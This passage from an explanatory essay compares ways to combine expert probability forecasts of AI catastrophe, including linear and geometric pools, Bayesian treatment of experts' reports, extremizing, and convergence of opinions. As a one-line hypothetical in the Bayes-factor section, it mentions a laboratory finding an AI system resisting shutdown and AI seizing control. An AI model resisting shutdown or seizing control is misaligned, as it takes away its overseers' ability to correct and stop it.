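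The linear pool has a good defence, however. The finding is evidence about the forecasters as well as about AI. Say it had a 50% chance of turning up in a world headed for catastrophe and a 5% chance otherwise. The sceptic would then have given it a probability of about 5.05%, and the concerned forecaster 14%. The concerned forecaster predicted it almost three times as well, so it seems odd to leave the weights at 50 and 50. Multiplying each weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to the finding, and rescaling, makes the weights 26.5% and 73.5%. The pool of the updated opinions is then

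0.265 × 1.2% + 0.735 × 71.4% = 52.8%

exactly as if the policymaker had pooled first. This always works. With E for the evidence and H for the claim, the reweighted pool is

Σ wᵢPᵢ(E)Pᵢ(H|E) / Σ wᵢPᵢ(E) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(H and E) / Σ wᵢPᵢ(E)

and the right-hand side is what someone who had pooled first would get by conditioning on E.

So the linear pool's inconsistency comes from updating the opinions without updating the weights. If the policymaker also reweighted the geometric pool, it would jump to 37.8% and lose the consistency that was its advantage. Whether she should reweight depends on what the weights mean. If a weight is the probability that a forecaster has the right model, Bayes' rule requires updating it. If it represents a forecaster's standing in the group, such as an equal right to be heard, one finding is no reason to change it.

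### Agreeing that two things are unrelated

The remaining axiom is the preservation of independence. If everyone thinks two events are unrelated, the pool should treat them as unrelated too:

if Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A) × Pᵢ(B) for every i, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The linear pool badly fails to preserve independence. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI catastrophe and a catastrophic engineered pandemic a 0.1% chance each, a worried colleague gives each 20%, and both think the two events are independent. The pooled chance of each is about 10%, so the chance of both would be about 1% if the pool preserved independence. Averaging their joint probabilities instead gives about 2%. The extra risk comes from uncertainty about which forecaster is right, because if one disaster happened, the worried colleague would look more credible about the other.

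Kyburg and Pittarelli turn this kind of mismatch into a losing bet. A coin lands heads with some unknown probability between 10% and 50%, and a gambler prices bets on two tosses by averaging the two extremes. That makes two heads 13% likely and heads followed by tails 17% likely. An opponent sells him a $100 ticket on two heads for $13 and buys from him a $150 ticket on heads-then-tails for $25.50. Both prices are fair by the gambler's figures. Yet if the coin's chance of heads is p, the opponent's average profit in dollars is

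−250p² + 150p − 12.5

which is positive everywhere between 10% and 50% and reaches $10 at 30%. At exactly 10% or 50% it is zero. The gambler is therefore safe if one of the two extremes is correct, and loses if the truth lies between them. The same is true of the linear pool more generally: it suits a person who thinks that one of the experts is right, and it can mislead a person who thinks that all of them are somewhat wrong.

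The geometric pool preserves independence better. Pennock and Wellman note that it always does so when only two events are in play, but can fail when a third event depends on both. Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that if there are five or more states, and the pooled odds between any two depend only on people's probabilities for those two, the only rules that preserve every shared independence are those that always copy one person. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should preserve every shared independence. Two events may be independent in everyone's probabilities by numerical accident, and a group loses nothing important if pooling disturbs that. Independence seems worth protecting only when it reflects how people think the world works.

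### Which axioms can go together?

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes |
| Eventwise independence and marginalisation | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | Only if the weights are updated too | Yes, with fixed weights |
| Preservation of independence | No | For two events on their own |

With three or more states, the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Aczél and Wagner proved a version of this in 1980, and McConway did in 1981. The main step is short, once one has shown that the same function D must apply to every event. Take two mutually exclusive events, and let x and y be the lists of probabilities that people give them. The pooled probability that one or the other happens must be the sum of the two pooled probabilities, and it can depend only on x + y. So

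D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

and the only functions of this kind that never go negative are weighted sums. Unanimity makes the weights add up to one. With only two states, the argument gets no grip, because the two events already cover everything. For a single yes-or-no question such as whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, then, eventwise independence gives no reason to prefer the linear pool. The reason appears only when someone asks about several outcomes.

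Pennock and Wellman credit Genest with a proof that only geometric pools satisfy both unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity. But Dietrich and List point out that other rules satisfy both, including some whose weights vary systematically with the opinions. Only the geometric pools remain if one also requires that the pooled probability of a state depend, apart from rescaling, only on the probabilities people give to that state. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) and Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, both report theorems of this form. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions technical and not especially compelling in themselves.

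Genest also showed in 1984 that no rule satisfies marginalisation, external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation together, except a dictatorship, which always adopts one person's probabilities. Only linear pools satisfy both marginalisation and unanimity preservation, and a linear pool with fixed weights on two people gives 52.8% or 36.3% depending on whether the group pools before or after updating on the evidence. A policymaker who always copied the sceptic would get 1.2% in either order. A dictatorship satisfies every axiom in the table, so satisfying them can't be enough to make a rule fair or accurate. Dietrich and List show that when people vote on whether claims are true instead of giving probabilities, even independence and respect for consensus together leave only dictatorship.

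According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek criticised judging pools by axioms, because a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one. That seems right about a pool that summarises a survey. It is less convincing for the policymaker, who will put the number into a cost-benefit analysis and revise it when news arrives. She is treating the number as a belief, so it matters to her if the result depends on whether she pools the judgments before or after updating on the news.

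### Arithmetic or geometric means for AI risk?

People who estimate AI risk have argued about the two averages for several years. One analysis put the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds in a large set of simulated forecasts. A critic noted that the arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%. This gap is nearly the same as the one between 1.7% and 10.1%, and the choice of average determined whether the result was reassuring.

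The critic's argument was about possible worlds. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two urns you draw from. In one urn, 0.12% of the balls are red, and in the other, 20% are. The chance of drawing a red ball is 10.06%, and anyone who took bets as though it were 1.7% would lose money. If the policymaker thinks that either the sceptic or the concerned forecaster describes the world correctly, and finds the two equally plausible, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same case for someone who has several models and believes that one of them is roughly right but can't tell which.

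But a forecaster's 20% is rarely a description of one kind of world. It is usually an overall judgment that already allows for the possibility that the sceptics are right. The policymaker might instead think of both forecasters as looking at the same evidence and misjudging its strength, one by a large factor in one direction and one by a similar factor in the other. Errors of that kind multiply the odds, so the natural middle is the geometric mean. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe the geometric pool as an average of the experts' evidence. Dietrich and List recommend it when everybody has the same information and interprets it differently, which is close to the situation of people who differ only in their priors. (For people with separate private evidence they prefer to multiply opinions instead of averaging them.)

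Some participants in the dispute have suggested using the geometric mean to combine different people's estimates, then the arithmetic mean over whatever uncertainty the policymaker still has about which world she is in. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell her whether the gap between 0.12% and 20% is noise in people's judgments or a real choice between two pictures of the world, and her answer can change the combined risk estimate sixfold.

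Averaging over worlds doesn't always favour the alarming forecast, either. Suppose one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year and another gives it 0.1%. Its expected lifetime is 10 years in the first expert's world and 1,000 in the second's, so someone who finds the two equally plausible should expect 505 years, 500 of which come from the second expert's world. A constant risk equal to the arithmetic mean, 5.05% a year, would give only about 20 years, so one has to average the quantity one cares about, here the lifetime, rather than the annual risk.

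The other main argument for the geometric pool is that the linear pool discards the information in extreme forecasts, since nobody would say one in a million without a good reason. *Average probabilities, not log odds* responds with the example of 20 tosses of a coin. One expert gives every sequence of heads and tails the same chance, about one in a million. Another gives a particular sequence 10%. The second expert's number is less extreme, but it is a far more surprising claim, and the expert presumably has some remarkable information about the coin. Whether a tiny probability is a bold claim therefore depends on the prior. The sceptic's 0.12% looks extreme to someone who starts at even odds, while the 20% looks extreme to someone who starts from the long record of human survival.

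A reader of the post offered a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes the tickets look well worth buying, while the geometric pool stays near one in 20 million. Someone else replied with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate how likely you are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Any formula that uses only the ten numbers must give the same answer in both cases. In the argument over AI, the sceptics think the high estimates are like the tenth person's in the lottery case, while the concerned forecasters think their estimates are like those of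 the person who looked up the sequence.

Results from resolved questions slightly favour the geometric pool. On about 850 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.130 for the geometric mean of the odds and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved both by roughly twice that difference. A simulation in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests a possible explanation. In it, experts watch the same process unfold but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to have the most extreme forecasts, so a rule that gives more weight to extreme forecasts, as the geometric pool does, performs well. This explanation is reasonable for elections and product launches, but nobody has watched the process to its end for AI catastrophe, and the extreme forecasters may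 have held extreme views from the start.

### What the score rewards

A scoring rule grades forecasters' probabilities against what happens. It is proper if forecasters expect to score best by reporting their probabilities honestly. The two best-known proper rules are the quadratic score, based on squared error, and the logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden found that the quadratic score matches linear pooling and the logarithmic score matches geometric pooling.

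To see exactly what the match means, suppose the policymaker must submit a forecast and could toss a coin to decide which forecaster to copy. She wants the number that beats the coin toss's average result by the largest margin she can guarantee.

| Penalty (lower is better) | If there is a catastrophe | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, copying by coin toss | 0.819 | 0.020 |
| Squared error, linear pool | 0.809 | 0.010 |
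| Logarithmic penalty, copying by coin toss | 4.167 | 0.112 |
| Logarithmic penalty, geometric pool | 4.072 | 0.017 |

The linear pool improves the squared error by 0.0099 in both cases, and the geometric pool improves the logarithmic penalty by 0.095 in both. No other pooled forecast guarantees as large an improvement under the same score, so a policymaker who knew which score she cared about could choose a pool. Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of score as a value judgment. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are nearly the same under the quadratic score but very different under the logarithmic score. That difference might not matter to an official deciding whether to insure against a flood, but it probably should matter to one deciding whether to worry about extinction.

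The geometric pool's guaranteed improvement doesn't make it more accurate than the linear pool, though. If the policymaker submitted the linear pool's 10.1% under the logarithmic score, she would do 1.87 better than the coin toss if there were a catastrophe, and only 0.006 better if there weren't. The geometric pool gains 0.095 in either case, so she should expect the linear pool to score better if the true risk is above about 4.8%, and the geometric pool to score better if it is below. She would therefore need to know roughly how large the risk is before she could choose the pool that will score best.

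Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, reaches a similar result by looking for the fairest compromise, defined as the set of probabilities closest, on average, to everyone's opinions. Measuring distance by squared differences gives the linear pool. Using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, gives the geometric pool if the divergence is measured from the pool to the individuals, but the linear pool if it is measured from the individuals to the pool. Pettigrew acknowledges that such results support no conclusion by themselves. They can only extend an existing argument for a way of measuring error into an argument for a way of pooling, or the reverse.

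### Whose weight?

Every result so far holds whatever the weights are. A linear pool satisfies marginalisation whether two forecasters get 50% of the weight each or one of them gets 99%, and a geometric pool is externally Bayesian in both cases.

| Weight on the concerned forecaster | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
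| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

With different weights, either rule can produce any probability between 0.12% and 20%. An equally weighted geometric pool gives 1.7%, the same as a linear pool with 8% of the weight on the concerned forecaster. For a geometric pool to match the equally weighted linear pool's 10.1%, the policymaker would have to give the concerned forecaster 85% of the weight. So if two officials disagree about whether to use an arithmetic or geometric mean for a single yes-or-no question, they may in effect be disagreeing about how much to trust each forecaster, without saying so.

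Equal weights are as much a choice as any others, and symmetry between people supports them only if the policymaker has no reason to trust one person more. Neyman and Roughgarden show how to learn good weights by adjusting them after each outcome, but this requires many outcomes. The axioms can't supply the weights when outcomes are scarce, because they contain no information about the forecasters. They specify how to combine the sceptic's prior with the concerned forecaster's once the policymaker has decided how much weight to give each.

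## What if each expert's judgment is treated as evidence?

A policymaker who has no good way to weight her forecasters could treat their answers as data instead of averaging them. When one of them says 20%, she asks how likely that forecaster was to give that answer if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and how likely if it isn't. She then uses those two likelihoods to update her own prior. Statisticians call someone who does this a supra-Bayesian.

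The approach came out of decision analysis. Winkler set out the decision-maker's problem in 1968 in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*. Peter Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he described as the first theory of consulting experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view. (He is not the Stephen Morris who criticised the common prior assumption.) The statisticians Lindley and French later developed the idea. If r₁, …, rₙ are the experts' reports and H is the claim, then

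posterior odds = prior odds × P(r₁, …, rₙ | H) / P(r₁, …, rₙ | not-H)

Suppose the policymaker's own prior for an AI catastrophe is 2%. She thinks the concerned forecaster would be 30% likely to report a figure around 20% if a catastrophe were coming, and 10% likely if not. She thinks the sceptic would be 20% likely to report a figure around 0.12% if a catastrophe were coming, and 40% likely if not. The reports then have Bayes factors of 3 and 1/2. If they are independent given whether a catastrophe is coming, her probability rises from 2% to about 3%. The calculation uses only how likely each expert was to report their figure in each case, not the figure itself. If the sceptic would have said 0.12% no matter what, the policymaker should ignore the answer.

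The policymaker must supply all of those likelihoods herself. Pennock and Wellman point out that the method requires someone to act as the supra-Bayesian, a prior for that person, and a joint distribution over everything the experts might believe. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could agree on such a rich model or say where it would come from, although they acknowledge that a strict Bayesian might regard the method as rationally required.

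### Shortcuts for the likelihoods

Morris later proposed a way around this work. In *Combining Expert Judgments*, he proved that in his model a decision-maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probability by her own and rescale the result. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that the rule doesn't let her allow for overlap between her judgment and the expert's. If both have read the same essays, for example, the expert's figure should change her probability less. She could allow for this when she calibrates the expert, but then she would be back to the task Morris wanted to avoid. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests that any useful definition of calibration must refer to a particular decision-maker.

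Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a similar rule as a heuristic for people who can't do the full calculation. They call it Upco. If one person's probability is p and the other's is q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

which means multiplying their odds. In one of their examples, two friends are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay and not of Paraguay. Each has odds of 3/2, so together they have 9/4, or about 69%. Any average would leave them at 60%, as though the second friend's opinion were no evidence at all. Upco gives the same answer as full Bayesian updating if, for instance, the chance of hearing a report of q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false.

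Under those likelihoods, a report of 50% is no evidence either way, and anything lower counts against the claim. That suits the question about Montevideo. For an AI catastrophe the result is absurd, because a policymaker at 1% who heard a forecaster say 20% would become less worried. Easwaran and colleagues therefore let the listener choose a different break-even point, the report that leaves her view unchanged. In their example, a basketball fan is asked whether the team will win tonight, and a listener who expects some wishful thinking might set the break-even point at 60%.

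| Report the policymaker would treat as no news | Bayes factor she gives to "20%" | Her probability, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/4 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 1 | 1% |
| 15% | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 25 | 20% |

In the second row she thinks people who work on AI risk say 20% regardless, so she doesn't change her probability. In the last row she uses her own probability as the break-even point and adopts the forecaster's view entirely. The break-even point determines how much the forecast influences her, as a weight would in an average, and she needs some view about where the forecaster started to set it.

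### Counting a shared prior once

The calculation is simplest when all the experts started from the same prior and then each found separate evidence. Write O₀ for the odds of the shared prior and Bᵢ for the Bayes factor of expert i's evidence. Expert i then reports odds of

Oᵢ = O₀ × Bᵢ

If the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the truth, someone who had all of them would multiply the shared prior odds by every Bayes factor. Each Bayes factor is Oᵢ/O₀, so

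pooled odds = O₀ × (O₁/O₀) × … × (Oₙ/O₀) = (O₁ × … × Oₙ) / O₀ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying n experts' odds counts the prior n times, so the rule divides by the prior odds n − 1 times to remove the extra copies. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three friends estimating the chance of sun on Saturday in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If all three say 80%, none has learned anything beyond the base rate and the answer should stay at 80%, but multiplying their odds gives 98.5%. Dividing by the square of the prior odds brings it back to 80%. If all three say 90% because each saw a different favourable sign, the corrected rule gives about 98%.

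Treating each expert's judgment as evidence means using the multiplicative pool. The policymaker can apply it to the 2023 adversarial collaboration's closing medians of 0.12% and 20% only after assuming a shared prior.

| Assumed shared prior | Bayes factor implied by the sceptic's 0.12% | Bayes factor implied by the concerned forecaster's 20% | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/832 | 1/4 | 0.03% |
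| 1% | 1/8.4 | 25 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 250 | 23% |

A higher assumed prior gives a lower pooled probability. The two reports are fixed, so if the forecasters started higher, they must have found more evidence against catastrophe to reach their present views. If both began at 50%, both found reassuring evidence, and the pooled probability is lower than either report. If both began at 0.1%, the sceptic learned almost nothing and the concerned forecaster found something alarming, so the pooled probability is slightly higher than either report.

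With more people, the result becomes extremely sensitive to the assumed prior. Suppose all eleven sceptics had said 0.12% and all eleven concerned participants 20%. The pooled probability would be 99.9% with a shared prior of 1%, but about one in 11 million with a shared prior of 3%. Neither figure is defensible, because the calculation treats the twenty-two judgments as independent evidence, and the participants had spent weeks reading and arguing about the same material.

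Evidence that people gather separately can also fail to be independent. In an example from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), two experts start from Laplace's flat prior over a coin's bias, and each sees a different toss land heads. Each expert then gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Someone who had seen both tosses would say 3/4, but multiplying the experts' odds gives 4 to 1, or 4/5. Multiplying the odds requires the two observed tosses to be independent given the result of the next toss, but they are independent only given the coin's bias.

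Multiplication works here if each expert reports a probability density over the coin's possible biases instead of a single probability. After seeing a head, each should hold a density of 2x, where x is the bias. The product of the two densities is proportional to x², which rescales to 3x² and has a mean of exactly 3/4. More generally, when opinions concern an objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, a 2010 result of Dietrich's cited in *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024). A survey that asks only for the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't collect the densities this calculation would need.

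### Who has heard the news?

Dietrich and List justify the multiplicative pool with an axiom they call individualwise Bayesianity. It requires the same result whether one person learns something privately before the group pools its opinions or the whole group learns it afterwards. With F for the pooling rule and L for the evidence,

F(P₁, …, Pᵢᴸ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pᵢ, …, Pₙ)ᴸ

They prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy it. If everyone begins by spreading probability evenly over the possible states, any opinion P₁ can be seen as the result of updating that even spread on some evidence. The axiom then says that the group's opinion must be multiplied by P₁. Repeating this for each person makes the group's opinion the product of all the individual opinions and one fixed function. That function is the group's opinion when everyone spreads probability evenly. If the experts share a prior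 p and nobody has private evidence, the group should stay at p, so the fixed function must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, as in the odds formula.

External Bayesianity, which the geometric pool satisfies, concerns evidence that everyone receives. The earlier example, a finding with a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of catastrophe, shows how the two axioms conflict.

| | Only the sceptic learns of it, then they pool | Both learn of it, then they pool | They pool, then update |
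|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.6% | 36.3% | 52.8% |
| Geometric pool | 5.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Multiplicative pool, shared prior of 1% | 23% | 75% | 23% |

The geometric pool dilutes the sceptic's private evidence because it takes only the square root of the Bayes factor. The multiplicative pool gives private evidence its full weight but counts public evidence twice. Razo and Cohen (2026), in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, trace the difference to the kind of inputs being combined. Two opinions about the same matter should each get an exponent of 1/2, while two separate factors should each get an exponent of 1. The algebra permits either, so whoever pools the judgments has to know which kind they are.

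Real groups fall somewhere between these cases. Dietrich and List note that when some evidence is known to a few members but not to all, neither pool is correct and a more complicated rule is needed. Easwaran and colleagues suggest fractional exponents. If five people's opinions seem to be worth those of three independent people, each gets an exponent of 3/5. They also warn against double-counting when people have already heard one another's views. Someone at 80% who meets two people at 60% moves to 90%. But if those two have already updated on each other, each is at 69%, and counting both takes the listener to 95% on the same evidence. Forecasters of AI risk have usually seen many other people's estimates before they give their own.

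### Experts who never shared a prior

The multiplicative pool goes wrong in a different way when the experts began from different priors. Suppose the sceptic started at 0.02% and the concerned forecaster at 4%, and both then found equally strong evidence for catastrophe, with a Bayes factor of 6. Their probabilities rise to 0.12% and 20%. A policymaker who assumes that both started at 1% will wrongly infer that the sceptic found evidence against catastrophe, with a Bayes factor of about 1/8, and that the concerned forecaster found evidence for it with a Bayes factor about four times the true value.

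If she knows their priors, she can avoid this by dividing each expert's odds by that expert's own prior odds. Write Rᵢ for expert i's prior odds and O* for the policymaker's prior odds. Then, for separate evidence,

pooled odds = O* × (O₁/R₁) × … × (Oₙ/Rₙ)

The factor for each of these two experts is 6. If they found the same evidence, she should count it once, so the combined factor is 6 instead of 36.

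| Method, for reports of 0.12% and 20% | Separate evidence | The same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker's own prior of 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Policymaker's own prior of 1% | 27% | 5.7% |
| Policymaker's own prior of 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Geometric pool of the experts' priors, 0.29% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

In the first three rows, the policymaker's prior has now replaced the experts' priors. A supra-Bayesian wants this because the policymaker is making the decision. But this makes hers the prior that counts, and someone who trusts a different official would get a different answer from the same evidence.

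A group with no outsider in charge needs some other prior. In an appendix, Dietrich and List propose a geometric pool of the members' priors, arguing that the priors rest on shared background information that people interpret differently. The bottom row uses this pool. Where the evidence is the same, it gives 1.7%, which the policymaker would also have got by geometrically pooling the final opinions, without asking about anyone's prior. Knowing the priors changes the group's answer only to the extent that members have private evidence. Dietrich and List describe their solution as "quite informationally demanding" because it requires each person's prior as well as their current opinion.

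### Can an expert report evidence without a prior?

Asking someone for a Bayes factor is reasonable when the evidence is specific. In the 2023 collaboration, for example, one sceptic's conditional forecasts implied a Bayes factor of about 1.1 for the discovery of dangerous abilities, and one concerned participant's forecasts implied about 1.5. A policymaker could use such figures without adopting either person's prior.

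Asking about everything an expert has learned is much harder, because the expert would have to say what they would believe without it. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that the question always makes sense. They discuss chicken-sexers, who according to philosophical lore learn to tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. Two of them look at the same chick, and one is 70% sure it is male while the other is 90% sure, perhaps because they are responding to different cues. It isn't clear that either probability can be divided into evidence and a response to evidence. An engineer who has trained AI systems for years and has come to distrust them may be in much the same position.

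Even a carefully stated Bayes factor usually contains some of the expert's prior. "AI causes a catastrophe" covers several possibilities, and the probability of the evidence given catastrophe is an average over them, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is:

P(E | H) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁ | H) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂ | H) + …

Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by seizing control or by helping terrorists, and a laboratory finds a system resisting shutdown. Everyone agrees that this finding is ten times as likely in worlds where AI seizes control as in safe worlds, and just as likely in worlds where terrorists use AI as in safe ones. An expert who thinks 90% of catastrophes would come from AI seizing control gives the finding a Bayes factor of 9.1 for catastrophe. One who thinks only 10% would gives it 1.9. Their factors differ only because they disagree about how a catastrophe would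 probably happen.

The policymaker can reduce this problem by asking about narrower outcomes, or by asking the experts for their evidence and judging it herself. But she may not be competent to judge it, and she would need the experts less if she were.

### Pushing the answer further out

Forecasting tournaments use a simpler adjustment that requires no one's individual prior. Extremizing pushes a pooled probability further from some starting point, on the theory that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and has moved only part of the way. If b is the odds at the starting point and g is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, one version is

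pooled odds = b × (g/b)ᵃ

Setting the exponent a to 1 leaves the geometric pool unchanged. Setting it to the number of forecasters gives the multiplicative pool, with b as the shared prior. Choosing a value in between amounts to guessing how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

| Exponent, for reports of 0.12% and 20% | Pushing away from 50% | Away from 1% | Away from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
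| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 2.9% | 23% |

People who extremize an average forecast usually push it away from 50%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that they should push it away from the base rate instead, and that they should sometimes make it less extreme. The choice of starting point hardly matters when the base rate is near 50%, but for an AI catastrophe it determines whether the adjustment raises or lowers the forecast probability.

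Another reason to extremize applies mainly to the linear pool. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end tend to pull an average of probabilities towards the middle. The median doesn't have this problem, and the mean of the log odds arguably doesn't either.

Extremizing has done well on questions that resolve soon. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and an extremized geometric mean of the odds had the lowest squared error. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports a test of extremizing with an exponent that Neyman had derived by assuming diminishing returns to additional forecasts. On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, this method beat most of the others tried. But the results depend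 on the exponent. In the Metaculus comparison that slightly favoured the geometric pool over the linear one, an exponent of 2.5 barely changed the unweighted geometric pool's squared error and raised its logarithmic penalty from 0.409 to 0.430. That may be because Metaculus forecasters had become less underconfident over the years.

The right exponent depends on how different the forecasters' information is. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from widely different sources need strong extremizing, while those of close collaborators need little. Superforecasters who work in teams already know a lot and share most of it, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that their average often needs little or no extremizing.

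The participants in the 2023 collaboration resembled such a team in what they had read and discussed, although some probably had experience they couldn't convey. That suggests an exponent only slightly above 1. Unlike a typical team, however, they had no agreed starting point to adjust from. On a question about next month's election, an analyst can find a reasonable base rate and check the exponent against hundreds of results. For AI catastrophe, choosing a base rate means taking a side in the dispute, and there are no results to check the exponent against.

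### Pooling without knowing the prior

In a computer science paper, *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) look for a way of combining forecasts that has the best worst-case guarantee when the experts' prior is unknown. In their model, the world is in one of two hidden states, each of which gives the event some chance of happening, as the state of the atmosphere does for rain. Two experts each receive a private signal about the state and report a probability for the event. The person combining the reports sees only those two numbers. She doesn't know how likely the event is in each state, how likely each state was to begin with, or how the signals depend on the state.

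They measure a rule by its regret, which is its expected squared error minus that of an imaginary observer who knows the whole model and sees both signals. Their rule combines the experts' log odds linearly. If the signals are independent given the state, its regret is at most 0.0255, and they prove that no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. The earlier rules they tested can all have regret above 0.03 when the probabilities of the states are unknown.

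The guarantee depends heavily on the signals being independent. If they can be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, which one can get by ignoring the experts and always answering 50%. But if one expert is known to have all the information the other has and more, the best rule has a worst-case regret of about 0.0225, even if we don't know which expert that is.

"Prior-agnostic" describes the person combining the judgments. The experts know the true prior and exactly how the signals arise, and they update without error. Two experts in this model can therefore differ only because they saw different signals, as the common prior assumption requires. The guarantee doesn't cover a sceptic and a concerned forecaster who started with different priors.

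The guarantee is also too loose for rare events. With squared error, regret is the average squared distance between a rule's answer and the all-knowing observer's, so a regret of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical error of about 16 percentage points. The linear pool's 10.1% and the geometric pool's 1.7% differ by only about 8 points, well within that error.

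## Can results so far show whose prior to trust?

People with different priors often end up agreeing if they watch the same events for long enough, as the two forecasters in the rainy town did within 200 days. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when this happens. If it covered AI risk, the policymaker could wait until shared evidence made the choice of prior unimportant.

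According to *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996), two people's opinions converge if they agree on which events are possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out the exact condition. Let P and Q be the two people's probabilities for infinite sequences of events. If Q rules out everything that P rules out, the person who holds Q can be certain that, after enough observations, the two will make almost identical forecasts about the entire remaining future.

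To see why, let Zₙ be how many times likelier Q made the first n observations than P did. Then

Zₙ₊₁ / Zₙ = Q(next observation | data so far) / P(next observation | data so far)

Under the condition, Z eventually settles at a finite value above zero. The left side is then close to 1, so both forecasters must be giving the next observation nearly the same probability. Neither can keep gaining on the other unless their forecasts keep differing.

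The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, while another spreads probability evenly over every possible bias. After a million tosses of a fair coin, they give almost the same probability of heads on the next toss. But the first is still certain that the long-run share of heads is exactly one half, and the second still assigns that exact value zero probability. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement will take, and an existential catastrophe would end the sequence of observations.

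### When people don't know how to read the data

The theorem is about forecasts of the sequence itself, but people who argue about AI usually want to know something they can't observe directly, such as whether advanced AI is dangerous by default. Older results show that people will eventually agree about such hidden facts too, provided that everyone knows how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that even slight uncertainty about those likelihoods can prevent agreement.

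Suppose the world is either dangerous or safe, and laboratories keep reporting incidents, some alarming and some not. Over time everyone learns the share r of incidents that are alarming. If people are unsure what share to expect in each world, their odds of danger settle at

prior odds × f(r | dangerous) / f(r | safe)

where f is the probability density that a person gives to a share of r in each kind of world. More incidents pin down r more precisely, but after that they add nothing. Say two forecasters both start at 1%, and r turns out to be 60%. One thinks that share equally likely in both worlds, because reporters seek out failures, and stays at 1%. The other thinks it five times likelier in a dangerous world and ends at 4.8%. They began with the same prior for danger and saw the same unlimited data, but they disagree permanently.

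Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even a vanishingly small amount of such uncertainty can leave a large disagreement. For example, Clara might be almost certain that the alarming share would be 70% in a dangerous world and 30% in a safe one, while David is almost certain of 71% and 29%. If the share settles at 70%, Clara concludes that the world is dangerous. David had nearly ruled out 70% in either world, so his conclusion depends on how he spread his tiny remaining doubt across other shares. If he thought a share of 70% was ten times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the same data moves him towards believing the world is safe.

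AI forecasters are much less certain than Clara and David about what to expect. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about whether very fast economic growth should raise or lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Waiting for more incidents may therefore not bring their forecasts closer together.

### Weighting people by their answers to other questions

Even when data doesn't bring experts to agreement, it may still show who deserves more weight. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Engineers and scientists have used it for questions such as how a volcano will behave or how long a dam will last. The experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn.

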